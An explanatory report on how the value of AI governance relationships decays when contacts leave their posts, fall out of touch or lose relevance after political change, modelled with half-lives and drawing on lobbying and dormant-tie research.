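# How governance relationships lose value, and what it costs to keep them through idle years

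## What governance relationships are and how they lose value

AI governance covers the laws, technical standards, company commitments and international agreements that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Many of the people who work on it, in think tanks, advocacy groups, universities and foundations, have no power to make decisions. They advise, draft, warn and bring parties together, which only works if others are willing to talk to them. For long stretches, no major law or treaty is possible. Then an accident, a scandal or an election opens a window, a limited period in which such a policy or agreement becomes possible, and the people who already know each other can start work at once.

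Economists call the value that a machine or building loses over time depreciation, and the term fits working relationships too. In this report, relationship stock means the contacts, trust, alliances and channels that a person or organisation can draw on at a given time. Depreciation is the loss of that stock's value over time, whatever the cause. Upkeep is the spending and effort that keep an existing relationship usable without seeking an immediate result.

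### What is in the stock

The simplest governance relationship is a contact in an office. For example, an analyst at a policy institute knows the aide who handles technology bills for a senator, and the aide reads what the analyst sends. Much of the relationship's value comes from the aide's job. If the aide went to work at a hospital, they would be just as friendly but of little use for an AI bill.

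Personal trust is different because it attaches to the person. A safety researcher at an AI company shows a government evaluator an unflattering test result before publication, confident that it will not leak. This kind of trust requires each person to trust the other and to believe that the other trusts them. In *Making democracy work*, a study of civic life and government in Italy, Putnam (1994) discusses David Hume's example of two farmers who could help each other with the harvest but don't. Neither wishes the other harm, and each would help if he were sure of help in return. Without that mutual confidence or a way to enforce a promise, the corn stays in the field. Trust can therefore fail between two trustworthy people because one no longer knows what the other thinks.

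A coalition joins organisations rather than individuals. A child-safety charity, a trade union and an AI safety group might back the same bill on chatbots and promise not to trade away the clauses the others care about most. The value of the relationship lies in that promise and in the members' habit of checking with each other before speaking to the press.

The equivalent between states is a channel, an agreed way for two governments or expert communities to reach each other, with named people or offices at both ends. Two foreign ministries might each name an official who will answer if an AI system on one side appears to be attacking networks on the other. Some channels are unofficial. Diplomats use the term Track II for talks between experts from different countries without their governments, and Track 1.5 for talks that officials join.

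In practice these assets overlap. A channel in which nobody trusts the person at the other end is little more than a phone number.

### Departure, disuse and context loss

In the example of the analyst and the senator's aide, the analyst might get nowhere with a new proposal three years later for at least three quite different reasons.

Departure is the loss that occurs when a contact leaves the post that made them useful, as when the aide takes another job. Disuse is the loss that occurs when two people who could still work together fall out of touch. The aide may still be at the same desk, but the two have not spoken since the last bill died, and a message from the analyst now looks like one from a stranger. If neither side has ended the relationship, it is a dormant tie, and how much of it a phone call can revive is an empirical question. Context loss occurs when a change of government,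 agenda or alignment makes an intact contact less useful. The aide may still be in the job and have had lunch with the analyst in March, but the senator has lost the committee seat, or the party has decided that AI rules are bad for business.

Context loss is the least obvious of these, but an example from irrigation shows how it can work. In *Constituting Social Capital and Collective Action*, Ostrom (1993) studied irrigation systems that farmers run themselves. She treated their shared rules as a form of social capital, meaning the networks, norms and trust that help people act together. She wanted to explain why many improvements to the physical works, funded by foreign donors, had made things worse. Farmers near the head of a canal get water first. If their dam is crude and needs constant repair, they also need the labour of the farmers downstream, which gives them a reason to share water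 fairly. Concrete headworks remove the need for that labour, and so remove that reason to share. The farmers' relationship lost value because something outside it had changed, even though nobody had moved away or stopped talking.

The causes are worth separating, even though calls go unanswered in every case, because regular contact can prevent only disuse. It can't keep an aide in a badly paid job or a senator on a committee, so a funder who pays for contact will not prevent the losses that elections cause.

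Staying in touch with an aide makes the relationship easier to replace when the aide leaves, but it does not prevent the loss. A person who stays in touch hears early about the departure, can ask for an introduction to the successor, and may find the aide useful again in a later post. These may be among the better reasons for upkeep. But the introduction starts a new relationship, in which trust has to be built again, and counting it as a continuation of the old one would understate how much rebuilding an organisation is doing.

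### Rates and half-lives

The simplest model of depreciation supposes that a stock shrinks at a constant rate, so that the loss in any short period is proportional to what remains. If the stock starts at S₀ and the rate is δ (delta) per year, then after t years

S(t) = S₀ · e^(−δt).

The half-life is the time in which the stock falls to half. Setting S(t) to S₀/2 gives

half-life = ln 2 / δ ≈ 0.69 / δ.

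A rate of 0.20 per year therefore means a half-life of about 3.5 years. A quarter of the stock remains after two half-lives, and an eighth remains after three.

Staff turnover is usually reported as a yearly percentage, which has to be converted to get δ. If 20% of contacts leave each year, δ is −ln(0.80), or about 0.22, and the half-life is 3.1 years. Using the percentage itself as δ makes little difference when turnover is low, but at 50% a year it gives a half-life of 1.4 years (0.69 / 0.50), when the correct figure is exactly one year.

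Now let all three causes work at once. A contact is still good after t years only if it has escaped departure and disuse and context loss. If the causes are independent, the chances of escaping each one multiply, and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents:

δ = δ(departure) + δ(disuse) + δ(context).

Half-lives do not add. Their reciprocals do, so the combined half-life is always shorter than the shortest of the separate ones.

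The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how this addition affects the case for upkeep. Two organisations each have 100 contacts, one in a legislature with high staff turnover, the other in a ministry where officials stay for decades but forget outsiders quickly. Both sets of contacts shrink at a total rate of 0.45 a year. The last column shows what happens if upkeep cuts losses from disuse to zero.

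| | Departure | Disuse | Context loss | Left after 4 years, no upkeep | Left after 4 years, perfect upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 17 | 30 |
| Ministry | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 17 | 55 |

Without upkeep, these two stocks of relationships both have a half-life of 1.5 years. Perfect upkeep lengthens it to 2.3 years in the legislature and 4.6 years in the ministry. The observed rate of decline alone is therefore close to useless for deciding whether to spend money on staying in touch.

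In the legislature row, disuse makes up a third of the total rate of loss, so it accounts for about 28 of the 83 contacts lost after four years. Preventing disuse would save only about 14 of them, because contacts who don't drift away can still change jobs or see the agenda change, and about half of the 28 would be lost in one of those ways within the four years.

The model is a crude one and it will mislead in some predictable ways:

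- The causes are often not independent. One election can remove an official and change the agenda on the same day. Adding a departure rate and a context rate then counts some contacts as lost twice, and the sum overstates the loss.
- The rates are not constant. Elections come on a calendar, so departure and context loss probably arrive in jumps. Disuse may be slow for a month and fast after a year, or the reverse.
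- Small stocks do not shrink smoothly. With five independent contacts, there is a 1 in 32 chance that all five survive a full half-life, and the same chance that none does. For a single channel between two states, a half-life means only the time after which the odds that it still works are even.

The half-life is still a reasonable summary of how quickly a governance relationship loses value, but choosing a remedy also requires knowing the cause.

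### Does trust wear out with use or fade without it?

So far we have treated disuse as one of the causes of loss. Researchers once disagreed about whether it causes loss at all, and the older literature on trust and social capital contains two views that lead to opposite recommendations.

One view is that goodwill is depleted a little each time it is used. The British economist Dennis Robertson gave this view its best-known form in 1954, when he asked what economists economise and answered that it is love. He argued that love is scarce, so a sensible society relies on self-interest where it can and saves love for when nothing else will do. On this view, a policy institute should leave the senator's aide alone in an idle year, because every request uses up some goodwill and silence uses up none.

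Hirschman (1984), in *Against Parsimony*, disagreed. He thought economists' standard assumption of a self-interested, isolated individual who computes costs and benefits and then chooses was too simple. He argued that benevolence, civic spirit and trust are moral resources. Unlike fuel, these resources may increase with use. They waste away when left unused, as a foreign language or the ability to play the piano does. On this view, governance relationships are at greater risk in idle years than in active ones.

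Hirschman also thought the comparison with skills went too far, because practice can improve a skill more or less indefinitely, while nobody can call on public spirit without limit. People who cite the essay often leave this out. He argued that moral resources shrink when a society asks too little of them, and also when it preaches them constantly and relies on them for everything. If the same is true of working relationships, they lose value quickly both when an aide never hears from the analyst and when the aide gets a request every week. Some level of contact in between would then do the least damage, but the essay has no data for estimating it.

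Ostrom was firmer about the effect of disuse. Her later chapter, *Social Capital: A Fad or a Fundamental Concept?* (2000), says that social capital differs from physical capital in a basic way because it wears out with disuse rather than use. She also gave a mechanism, which Hirschman's piano does not supply. A joint activity works only while everyone remembers the same routine in the same way, and the more people it involves, the more likely it is that one of them forgets. If each member has a 10% chance of forgetting in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 19% for a pair and 57% for a group of eight. The rates add across people as they do across causes, which suggests that a broad coalition may lose its working habits much faster than any two of its members lose touch.

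In the same chapter she attributed decay to turnover as well as disuse. As members leave and others join, unless somebody teaches the newcomers how things work, eventually no one is sure how the group used to do them. The members must then repeat most of the work of starting up or give up the benefit.

Not everyone accepts that these relationships are usefully described as capital. Ostrom and Ahn (2008), in *The Meaning of Social Capital and its Link to Collective Action*, conceded that many criticisms of the concept were valid, and cited the economist Robert Solow's complaint about vague ideas and casual empiricism in the research. They still held that social capital, if carefully defined, could belong alongside physical and human capital. Uphoff (2000) listed as an open question whether social capital lasts once created or depreciates. He doubted that comparing it with physical capital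 would settle the question, since the two may not form in the same way.

That caution seems right, because Hirschman was writing about the civic spirit of whole societies and Ostrom largely about farmers who share a canal. Neither measured what happens when an analyst and an aide stop writing to each other. Their arguments make it hard to believe that an unused relationship keeps its value without upkeep, as the fuel-tank picture implies, but they don't give a rate of loss. Even if disuse eroded relationships quickly, paying for upkeep would be justified only where enough of them survived departures and politics. We therefore need to know which cause leads to the most loss and how much of that loss money can prevent.

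## When contacts leave their posts

A contact's departure is the easiest cause of loss to study because it happens on a known date. The best measurements come from lobbying in Washington. From the late 1990s, US law required lobbying firms to report every six months what each client paid them and which lobbyists did the work, so researchers could check whether payments fell when a lobbyist lost a contact.

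### The price of losing a senator

Many lobbyists once worked for members of Congress. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that the lobbying revenue of former Senate aides fell by 24% after the senator they had worked for left office. The drop fits what outsiders tend to assume, which is that these lobbyists sell access to old friends. Lobbyists more often say that clients pay for ability and for knowledge of how government works, but neither should disappear when one politician leaves office.

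Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used half-yearly revenue data from 1998 to 2008 for 1,113 lobbyists who had been congressional staff. When a senator left, they compared the change in revenue for lobbyists who had worked for that senator with the change over the same months for lobbyists whose former bosses belonged to the same party and chamber and stayed. Looking at changes in each lobbyist's revenue removes the effect of fixed traits such as talent or education, and comparing only within a party and chamber removes the losses that a whole party's lobbyists suffer after a bad election. Senators' exits affected 88 lobbyists, and exits from the House of Representatives affected 145.

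After a typical former aide lost the contact, the total value of the contracts naming them was about $182,000 a year lower. Their pay did not fall by that much, because the study credits each lobbyist with the full value of every contract that names them, even if four people share the work.

The 24% is a difference in logarithms. The exact conversion, 1 − e^(−0.24), gives a fall of 21%. With a standard error of 0.07, the 95% range is roughly 10% to 31%. The same conversion would slightly reduce the study's other estimates of lost revenue.

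Revenue dropped in the first six months after the senator left, recovered a little, and was still 20% lower three years later. If these lobbyists could easily have replaced the contact, most of the gap should have closed by then.

The loss also depended on how much power the departing politician had. Former aides of senators on the Finance Committee lost 36%, and those of senators on Appropriations lost 31%. In the House, former aides of members of Ways and Means, the tax-writing committee, lost 35%. When the politician sat on none of the main money committees, the study found no detectable loss in either chamber. The published version adds that the loss grows with a senator's seniority. An aide's fondness for a former boss presumably doesn't depend on the boss's committee seats, so clients seem to have been paying for what the politician could do in office.

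The timing of the fall in revenue counts against other explanations. Revenue showed no downward trend before the senator left, as it would have if weak lobbyists had worked for weak senators and both were already in decline. Nor did it spike beforehand, as it would have if lobbyists had exploited the connection more heavily in the senator's last months. Revenue in the final half-year in office, which includes election day, was close to its earlier level, so a lobbyist's failing business is unlikely to have caused the senator to lose the seat.

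The result also held when the researchers allowed each lobbyist a separate time trend and controlled for the lobbying firm. The economics blog post *The Value of Political Connections* (Marginal Revolution, 2010) quotes a passage from the paper reporting the same sharp fall in a small group of unexpected exits. Unexpected exits are useful evidence because a planned retirement gives everyone time to adjust. Overall, the evidence that the departure caused the loss is strong.

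### What the other 76% shows

The 76% of revenue that a lobbyist keeps after the senator leaves office comes from all the lobbyist's assets, including other contacts, knowledge of procedure and clients who would find it a nuisance to switch. The study can't separate these, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the relationship with the senator survives. It shows that about a quarter of the lobbyist's revenue depended on that relationship and on the senator staying in office.

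The 24% drop is a one-time loss, so it can't be used as the depreciation rate in the half-life formula. Converting it to a yearly rate would also require knowing how often senators leave.

The 76% may also be too high, because it covers only those who kept lobbying. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that having a former boss still in the Senate raised a former aide's chance of working as a lobbyist by 23 percentage points, against an average of 62%. If losing the senator cuts the share still lobbying from 62% to 39%, and those who remain bring in 21% less, average revenue across the whole group falls by about half, counting the dropouts as zero. This calculation is crude, since some of the dropouts probably left for jobs they preferred. But an organisation that surveys only the lobbyists who stayed would miss much of the loss.

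These results apply only partly to AI governance, and the 24% figure has no obvious equivalent there. Working in a senator's office for years creates a closer tie than most policy analysts have with any official, and the study warns against extending its estimates to lobbyists with no government experience. A think tank also has no clients who leave when its access gets worse, so it may take longer to notice the decline. A contact's value probably still depends on holding office, since an AI bill needs people with votes and drafting power as much as a tax bill does.

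### Ties to the people who do the work

A senator's aides influence who gets a meeting and which papers the senator sees. McCrain (2020), in *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress*, argued that a former staffer's most valuable contacts are these aides rather than the senator. He studied 2,524 congressional staff who became lobbyists between 2000 and 2016. For each one, he counted the former office colleagues who still worked in Congress during the lobbyist's first year in the job.

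Lobbyists with 10% more of these ties brought in about 2.7% more revenue. By the same estimate, a lobbyist with half as many ties as another would bring in about 17% less. Having 128 ties instead of the average 70 predicted an extra $118,000 a year. *Cashing In On Connections*, McCrain's earlier summary of the work, gives $155,000 for the same difference, so the dollar figure is rough.

This comparison is weak because it compares different people. An able and sociable aide will collect more ties, and might have made a better lobbyist even without them. McCrain controlled for job rank, years in Congress and the number of offices each person had worked in, among other things, and the association held. He also followed the same lobbyists over time as their former colleagues left Congress, which is much closer to a test of depreciation. This estimate was similar in size but not statistically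 significant (p = 0.11). One reason may be that a lobbyist's count of old colleagues can only fall as the lobbyist gains experience, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

McCrain's results also seem to contradict the 24% figure. Once he controlled for staff ties and for the rank of a lobbyist's last job in Congress, a tie to a serving senator no longer predicted significantly more revenue. He concluded that rank was an important omission from earlier work. That criticism applies less to Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, who compared lobbyists before and after their senator left office, because each lobbyist's last rank in Congress did not change between the two dates.

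A better explanation for the difference between the two studies may be that a senator's exit closes an office. The aides who worked there lose their jobs on the same day, and some leave Congress. Part of the 24% could therefore come from losing several staff contacts at once, though neither study measures how much. An AI policy institute with five friendly contacts in one senator's office could lose all five when that senator leaves.

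McCrain also repeated the comparison for lobbyists in their second to tenth years and found no substantial decline in what surviving ties predicted. Old colleagues still in Congress seem to have remained about as valuable as before, which suggests that departures did more harm than time. But lobbyists have good reason to stay in touch, so this result does not show how years without contact would affect a tie.

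Strickland (2020), in *The Declining Value of Revolving‐Door Lobbyists*, found a related pattern among former lawmakers in the American states. High turnover in a legislature produces more former legislators who might become lobbyists, but it also leaves each of them with fewer old colleagues in the chamber, so interest groups hire fewer of them. Because this evidence is about hiring, it shows that clients act as though connections expire, but not how quickly they do. A think tank that recruits a former official for their contacts could count how many of those contacts are still in post.

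### From tenure to half-life

Suppose an AI policy institute has 20 contacts in government, who stay in their posts for three years on average and whose chance of leaving is the same every month. The exit rate δ is then 1/3 per year, and the half-life is 0.69 × 3, or about 2.1 years. After four years, 20 × e^(−4/3), or about 5, are still in their posts.

Half of the 20 contacts have left after two years, and only 7 remain after three. The average stay is still three years because a few people stay for a very long time.

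| Mean tenure | Share leaving each year | Half-life | Left of 20 after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 39% | 1.4 years | 2.7 |
| 3 years | 28% | 2.1 years | 5.3 |
| 5 years | 18% | 3.5 years | 9.0 |
| 10 years | 10% | 6.9 years | 13.4 |

The lobbying data give a rough estimate of how quickly elected politicians leave their posts. About 21% of the former staff turned lobbyists studied by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues saw a former boss leave Congress, over an average of 4.7 years of data per lobbyist. That is about 5% a year, or a half-life of around 14 years. The true rate is probably higher, because some of these lobbyists had no former boss left in Congress.

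Aides have reasons to move even when the politician stays. McCrain explains that each office has a fixed allocation for salaries, so a junior aide may have to wait years for someone above to leave. Moving to another office can bring promotion sooner. He also notes that staff prefer not to work for members in competitive seats, where they could lose their jobs at an election every two years. An institute will therefore overestimate how long its contacts in an office will last if it bases the prediction on the politician's expected time in office.

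Official statistics on tenure and turnover need care in this formula because many measure how long current staff have been in post so far, not how long they stay in total. If the chance of leaving is constant and the workforce is stable, the average time served so far equals the average completed stay. But if everyone serves exactly four years and start dates are evenly spread, the average time served so far is two years. A published figure of two years could therefore describe either workforce, though the institute would lose its contacts at very different speeds.

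What counts as leaving also matters. American political appointees usually leave when the president who appointed them does. British civil servants keep their jobs through a change of government, but they may move from AI to pensions without leaving the civil service. Someone who needs an official working on AI loses the contact in either case, but a count of people who quit government would include only the appointees.

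For these reasons, an institute may learn more from its own records. It can take a list of contacts from a fixed date and check who still holds the same post, who has moved to another relevant one and who has left the field. The count will be imprecise. With 20 contacts and a true mean tenure of three years, there is about an 80% chance that between 3 and 7 still hold the same post after four years. A count of 3 would suggest a mean tenure of 2.1 years, and a count of 7 would suggest 3.8. An institute could therefore distinguish a fast-moving legislature from a slow ministry, but could not detect a slight rise in turnover.

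### When many contacts leave at once

The 80% figure depends on contacts leaving independently of each other, but many politicians leave together after an election. In the lobbying study, about half of politicians' exits were voluntary retirements, and the next largest group were defeats. Most retirements and nearly all defeats take effect on the same day, when the new Congress begins.

The problem is worse for political appointees. Suppose that ordinary job changes would leave ten or eleven of the institute's 20 contacts in post after four years, and that an election just before then has an even chance of removing all of them. The expected number remaining is still about five, as in the constant-rate example, but the actual number will almost always be either about ten or zero.

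When a relationship starts also matters. An appointee met in the first month of a presidential term may stay in post for nearly four years, while one met in the third year may have little more than a year left. The relationship could last much longer if the president wins again, but the analyst can't count on that. A constant exit rate doesn't capture this difference, because it implies the same expected life for every new contact regardless of the start date.

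Spreading contacts across parties, and between appointees and career officials, makes losing all of them together much less likely, though it does not raise the average number who stay in their posts. A small organisation may still gain more from knowing one office well than from knowing four slightly. Spreading contacts also can't protect against the change of agenda that an election brings, which affects even the contacts who keep their jobs.

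### Contacts who take the relationship with them

Some people who leave a post move to another where they are just as useful, because trust attaches to the person and can move with them. So far, the example has included them among the contacts lost. If a quarter of those who leave make such a move, the effective exit rate falls from 0.33 to 0.25 a year. The half-life rises from 2.1 to 2.8 years, and about 7 useful contacts remain after four years instead of 5.

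McCrain's data suggest that contacts who change jobs are worth following. When a former colleague takes a job with a newly elected member, a lobbyist can gain a contact in an office where they previously knew nobody. McCrain counted the congressional offices where a lobbyist had not worked but knew a former colleague. Each additional office predicted about 2.5% more revenue, and about eight of them predicted as much as one direct tie to a senator.

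Movement into government can be even more valuable. Egerod and McCrain found that when a lobbyist leaves a firm for a government job, the firm gains a connection and its revenue rises by 36%, or roughly $320,000 a year. Connections to congressional offices were worth more than connections to executive agencies. The 36% gain is not comparable to the 24% loss, because it describes a whole firm rather than a single lobbyist's business. Still, the result suggests that a research institute may gain governance contacts when its staff leave for government, since an AI researcher who joins a ministry already knows whom to call at the institute and whose work to trust.

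LegiStorm, a company that sells data on Congress, says people move in both directions between government and the private sector, in a pattern that has stayed remarkably steady. A former official who looks useless to an institute this year may therefore return to government later, though the institute cannot know when or in what role. That possibility is a good reason to stay in touch with former officials if it takes little time or money, but a weak reason to spend much of either.

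Wirsching explains in *Sorting for K Street* that a 2007 US law barred former congressional staff who became lobbyists from contacting their ex-employers in Congress for a year if they had earned at least 75% of a member's salary. Using records for all congressional staff from 2001 to 2016, she found that staff kept their pay below that threshold, which left them outside the ban.

Strickland found that longer cooling-off periods had little or no effect on how many former state legislators became lobbyists. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues thought that such periods could make lobbying much less attractive, because connections lose value while people wait. At the exit rate in the 20-contact example, a former aide would lose 28% of their contacts during a one-year ban. For an institute whose best contact has just left Congress for an AI company's lobbying team, a ban of this kind may delay that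 person's use of their old ties by a year but leave most of them intact.

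## What happens to ties that go unused

A former aide who waits out a one-year lobbying ban may also stop talking to contacts who keep their jobs, and those contacts may not respond as they used to once the ban ends. Researchers have found seemingly incompatible effects of such silence. Those who track networks over time find that ties disappear surprisingly quickly, but when researchers ask people to call someone they last spoke to years ago, the callers report that it went well.

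### How fast contact lapses

The sociologist Ronald Burt's *Bridge decay* (2002) is usually cited as evidence that ties are lost quickly. Burt followed bankers' working relationships over four years, focusing on bridges, which are ties between people whose other contacts belong to separate groups. The study is usually quoted as finding that nine in ten bridges were gone a year later, which would mean a half-life of 3.6 months.

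That number depends heavily on what counts as a tie. Kleinbaum (2018), in *Reorganization and Tie Decay Choices*, says Burt's data on bankers cover ties of "frequent and substantial business". By that standard, two bankers who closed a deal in March and have had nothing to work on since count as a lost tie, even if either would take the other's call at once.

Burt also thought that some of this loss was healthy. Circumstances bring people together, and they form relationships because it would be rude not to. Some then discover that they dislike each other or can't work together, and they gradually move on to people who suit them better. A count of lapsed ties includes these relationships, even though nobody is worse off without them.

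Even so, the result is a concern for AI governance, because most ties between a policy institute and a ministry are bridges. The analyst's friends work at other institutes and the official's friends work in other departments, so neither is likely to hear about the other through friends.

Kleinbaum studied friendships at an American business school that assigned first-year students to class sections at random in the autumn and reshuffled them at random in January, so it was random which students stopped meeting in class. In mid-November and again in early February, 275 students ticked the names of the classmates they spent free time with. Over those roughly twelve weeks, the average student lost about 12 of 30 friendships and gained 20 new ones. That 39% loss implies a half-life of just under four months, close to the figure for Burt's bridges.

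The friendships were very young, however, and the February survey covered only the past month, so it would leave out a friend last seen in December. Being placed in different sections also made a friendship only about 15% more likely to lapse, so most of the losses would have happened without the reshuffle.

In the study, a friendship was 41% less likely to lapse during separation if both students had named each other in November than if only one had. The average pair had nearly ten mutual friends and was 32% less likely to lose touch than a similar pair with one.

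In models that control for mutual friends and for whether both students had named each other, students were more likely to drop classmates whose friends came from groups that didn't otherwise mix. This looks more like Burt's result than like strategic networking. Without those controls, students seemed more likely to keep such classmates, and Kleinbaum reads this as evidence that people keep their valuable contacts.

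If the finding about mutual friends also applies to working relationships, an official who knows three people at an institute will lose touch with it more slowly than one who knows only its director. An institute could help officials get to know more of its staff by sending more than one person to meetings.

Other research gives slower rates. Rondi, Levin and De Massis, in *The Reconnection Process*, cite an estimate by Marin and Hampton that between a third and half of a person's ties turn over in a year, even in fairly stable periods. If all of that turnover were loss, the half-life of a tie would be between 1 and 1.7 years. Roberts and Dunbar followed school leavers for 18 months and looked at emotional closeness as well as contact. Friends grew less close when they saw less of each other and did less together, while ties to relatives weakened less. Working contacts are presumably more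 like friends than relatives in this respect.

### Calling after three years of silence

Levin, Walter and Murnighan (2011), in *Dormant Ties*, tested what happens when someone gets back in touch, which none of these studies did. They were arguing against a view they quote from Burt, that relationships "die of natural causes unless an effort is made".

In one study, researchers asked 224 executives taking business degrees in the US and Canada to choose a work project that mattered to their careers. Each executive then had to seek advice on it from two people they had not communicated with for at least three years, one formerly close and one formerly distant. The researchers encouraged them to phone or meet rather than write.

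Each executive had already listed about ten people they were consulting on the same project. For comparison, the researchers drew two names at random from each list, one close and one distant where possible. About a month later the executives rated all four contacts, and 129 executives (58%) completed both surveys.

The main measure, useful knowledge, was the average answer to six questions about how much the contact had helped the project. The questions covered direct answers, pointers to other sources, help in thinking a problem through, confirmation of ideas, the legitimacy of having consulted the contact, and the overall contribution. A score of 4 meant no effect, 5 a somewhat positive effect and 6 a positive effect. For trust, the executives rated how strongly they agreed that the contact was extremely concerned about their welfare.

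| Contact | Useful knowledge | Unexpected insights | Trust | Shared perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, close | 5.63 | 5.07 | 5.86 | 5.80 |
| Current, in between | 5.41 | 4.79 | 5.12 | 5.14 |
| Current, distant | 5.20 | 4.94 | 4.17 | 4.49 |
| Silent for 3+ years, once close | 5.70 | 5.72 | 5.47 | 5.51 |
| Silent for 3+ years, once distant | 5.59 | 5.93 | 4.50 | 4.71 |

Old contacts were about as useful as close current ones and clearly more useful than distant current ones. The difference between 5.70 and 5.63 is too small to mean anything by itself. After adjusting for the features of each project and relationship, Levin and colleagues estimated that formerly close contacts had an advantage of about a quarter of a point over close current ones.

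The old contacts had that advantage because they had spent the intervening years learning things the executives didn't know. It disappeared once the researchers accounted for unexpected insights. The usefulness score is therefore a poor measure of how much of the old relationship survived, because it also includes value that built up while the two were out of touch. An official who has moved from the trade ministry to the digital ministry since the last conversation might be more useful for the same reason.

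Trust is a better measure of whether a tie survives. Formerly close contacts scored 5.47 on trust, compared with 5.86 for current close contacts and 4.17 for distant ones. If the former contacts were once trusted as much as current close ones, they had kept 77% of the extra trust that close ties have over distant ones. The same calculation using the estimates with the fullest controls gives 64%. If the losses occurred at a steady rate over three years, they imply a half-life of five to eight years for this extra trust, far longer than any half-life for contact.

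This range is only a rough guide. Nobody measured trust before the silence began, so the comparison is between different people. Some of the silences lasted much longer than three years, which would mean trust fades more slowly than the range suggests. But the executives chose whom to call and probably avoided people they no longer trusted, so the range may also understate the loss.

The researchers also checked whether the executives had picked the only two useful contacts they had. They asked another 116 executives to rank ten dormant contacts and then consult their first choice and one drawn at random from the other nine. Among the 95 who reported back, contacts near the bottom of the list were about as useful as those at the top. Executives evidently have more than two useful old contacts, although ten is a small fraction of the hundreds or thousands of people an executive has known.

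Consulting the old contacts also took less time. The reported figures convert to about three hours with a typical close current contact and about 80 minutes with a formerly close one. But the typical project was already four months old, so current contacts had had longer to build up those hours.

A more serious limit is that the ratings cover only conversations that took place, so they don't measure how many old contacts would never return a call. The executives also had a harmless excuse for calling, because a course required it, which an analyst who calls an old contact the week before a vote does not have.

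### Choosing whom to call

Walter, Levin and Murnighan (2015), in *Reconnection Choices*, asked which old contacts are worth the effort. Executives again ranked ten contacts and called their first choice and one other, but this time they described each relationship before making contact. This order matters because an executive who has just had a helpful conversation may decide that the person was trustworthy all along. Of 156 executives, 117 completed the surveys both before and after the calls.

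Executives got more from contacts who were senior to them, whom they trusted, and whom they expected to be willing to help. They got slightly less from people they used to talk to often, presumably because they already knew much the same things. The effects were modest. A contact clearly senior to the executive scored about a third of a point higher than an equal, and one the executive used to speak to every three months scored about a quarter of a point higher than one they used to speak to weekly.

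Knowing what an old contact had been doing during the silence made no detectable difference to what executives got from the call, and neither did having mutual contacts. Reading about an official's promotions is an easy way to keep up and may help an analyst decide whom to call, but the data provide no evidence that it improves the conversation.

The executives, however, preferred the people they had known longest and talked to most. Seniority, trust and willingness to help had no clear effect on how they ranked people. Walter and colleagues attribute this to nervousness. In 60% of a sample of 25 essays about the exercise, executives mentioned without being asked that they had felt nervous beforehand. In a separate online experiment with 344 people, those who imagined contacting someone they had once spent a lot of time with reported less anxiety.

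The paper overstates its results when it describes the preferred contacts as among the least valuable. The executives' first choices were not significantly worse than the rest, but they were no better either, so the executives' instincts about whom to call were of little use.

The danger for a policy institute is that staff will keep calling the friendly former colleague and put off calling the senior official they met only a few times. Calling the official may well be worth the discomfort. When the researchers asked again a year later, the contacts who had helped most at first also tended to be the ones who had helped most in the year since.

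### How revival goes wrong

Only one executive in the first study met a contact who had held a grudge. But surveys of the caller are likely to miss less obvious failures, because a caller who gets a polite answer may not realise that the other person is holding back.

Rondi and colleagues therefore looked at both sides. They conducted 71 interviews with managers, suppliers and trade body officials in the textile industry of northern Italy, and watched old acquaintances run into each other at trade fairs. The industry suits the question because a specialist's skill may matter for one season's fashion and then not again for years, so nobody can stay in touch with everyone they might need. AI policy is similar in that an expert on chip exports or election rules can be essential one year and not needed for the next three.

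In the cases collected, reviving an unused tie depended on whether the two people remembered each other, caught up properly and saw the relationship the same way.

A tie could end immediately if one person forgot the other. Early in his career, one manager met the head of a large company at an event, who invited him to call for advice. When he rang a few months later, he had to introduce himself twice to the secretary and again to the company head, who finally remembered him as the young guy with very big hopes. The manager was so embarrassed that he never made his request or called again.

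Policy contacts are prone to fading when unused because they are lopsided. An analyst may remember a 20-minute meeting with a deputy minister for years, but the deputy minister, who had six such meetings that day, may soon forget it.

Some people skipped catching up and went straight to the request, which made the call look purely self-interested. Others pried, like the man who asked an old acquaintance whether his former employer had at least paid him well when he left. The acquaintance ended the conversation as soon as he politely could. In the successful exchanges, both people briefly described the missing years, and how personal they got matched how well they had once known each other.

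The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because each side may think the relationship is obvious. A research manager called a former employee who had become chief executive of another firm to ask for help with some technical recipes. The former employee said he no longer dealt with such details and soon hung up. The manager later suspected he had sounded like a boss. An analyst could make the same mistake with a former intern who now runs a minister's office.

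Interests can also change while a tie is idle. Another manager liked and trusted the former colleague who called him, but knew that his own company was about to enter the caller's market, so he explained the conflict and declined to help. In this report's terms, that is context loss rather than disuse, and it came to light only when the caller tried to revive the tie.

These interviews can't show how often revival fails, but they help explain why failure is so hard to see from one side and why a clumsy phone call may end a tie that has lasted through years of silence. Rondi and colleagues report that a follow-up experiment with American workers supported the same three conditions.

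### Lapsed contact is not lost value

The fast-loss studies measure whether two people are still in touch, while the dormant-tie studies measure what a person gets from a former contact whom they chose and managed to reach. Two people can therefore lose touch within months and still have a tie that is useful years later. Burt later made a similar point in a 2005 footnote, which Levin and colleagues quote. He wrote that when events pull friends apart, the friendship "goes into remission" until an occasion revives it.

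The difference changes the arithmetic of upkeep. Let *a* be the share of contacts still in touch after some years, among those who have neither left nor become irrelevant. Let *r* be the share of the lapsed ones who would help if someone asked. Then

usable share = a + (1 − a) · r.

The earlier model assumed, in effect, that r is zero, meaning that no lapsed contacts can be revived. In the invented ministry example, perfect upkeep left 55 contacts after four years instead of 17, so it saved 38. If half of the lapsed contacts can be revived when needed, about 36 are usable without upkeep, and staying in touch saves only 19. If four in five can be revived, it saves about 8.

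The gain from preventing disuse is proportional to 1 − r, so an organisation that treats all its lapsed contacts as lost will overestimate the value of upkeep, possibly by a lot.

Recovering a tie also takes time, since it may take a call, a coffee and a second conversation before anyone can decently ask for anything. If a committee will finish its draft of an AI bill in ten days, some contacts who would have been useful within two months won't be ready in time. In practice, r is lower in a short window than in a long one.

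### Would an official answer?

No study described here measures r for government officials. The executives' results probably overstate it, mainly because the executives could choose whom to contact, and any of a dozen old colleagues might have had a useful thought about a work project. But an analyst who wants to change a clause on testing AI models needs the official who is drafting it, who may be someone the analyst met once at a conference and would have ranked fortieth.

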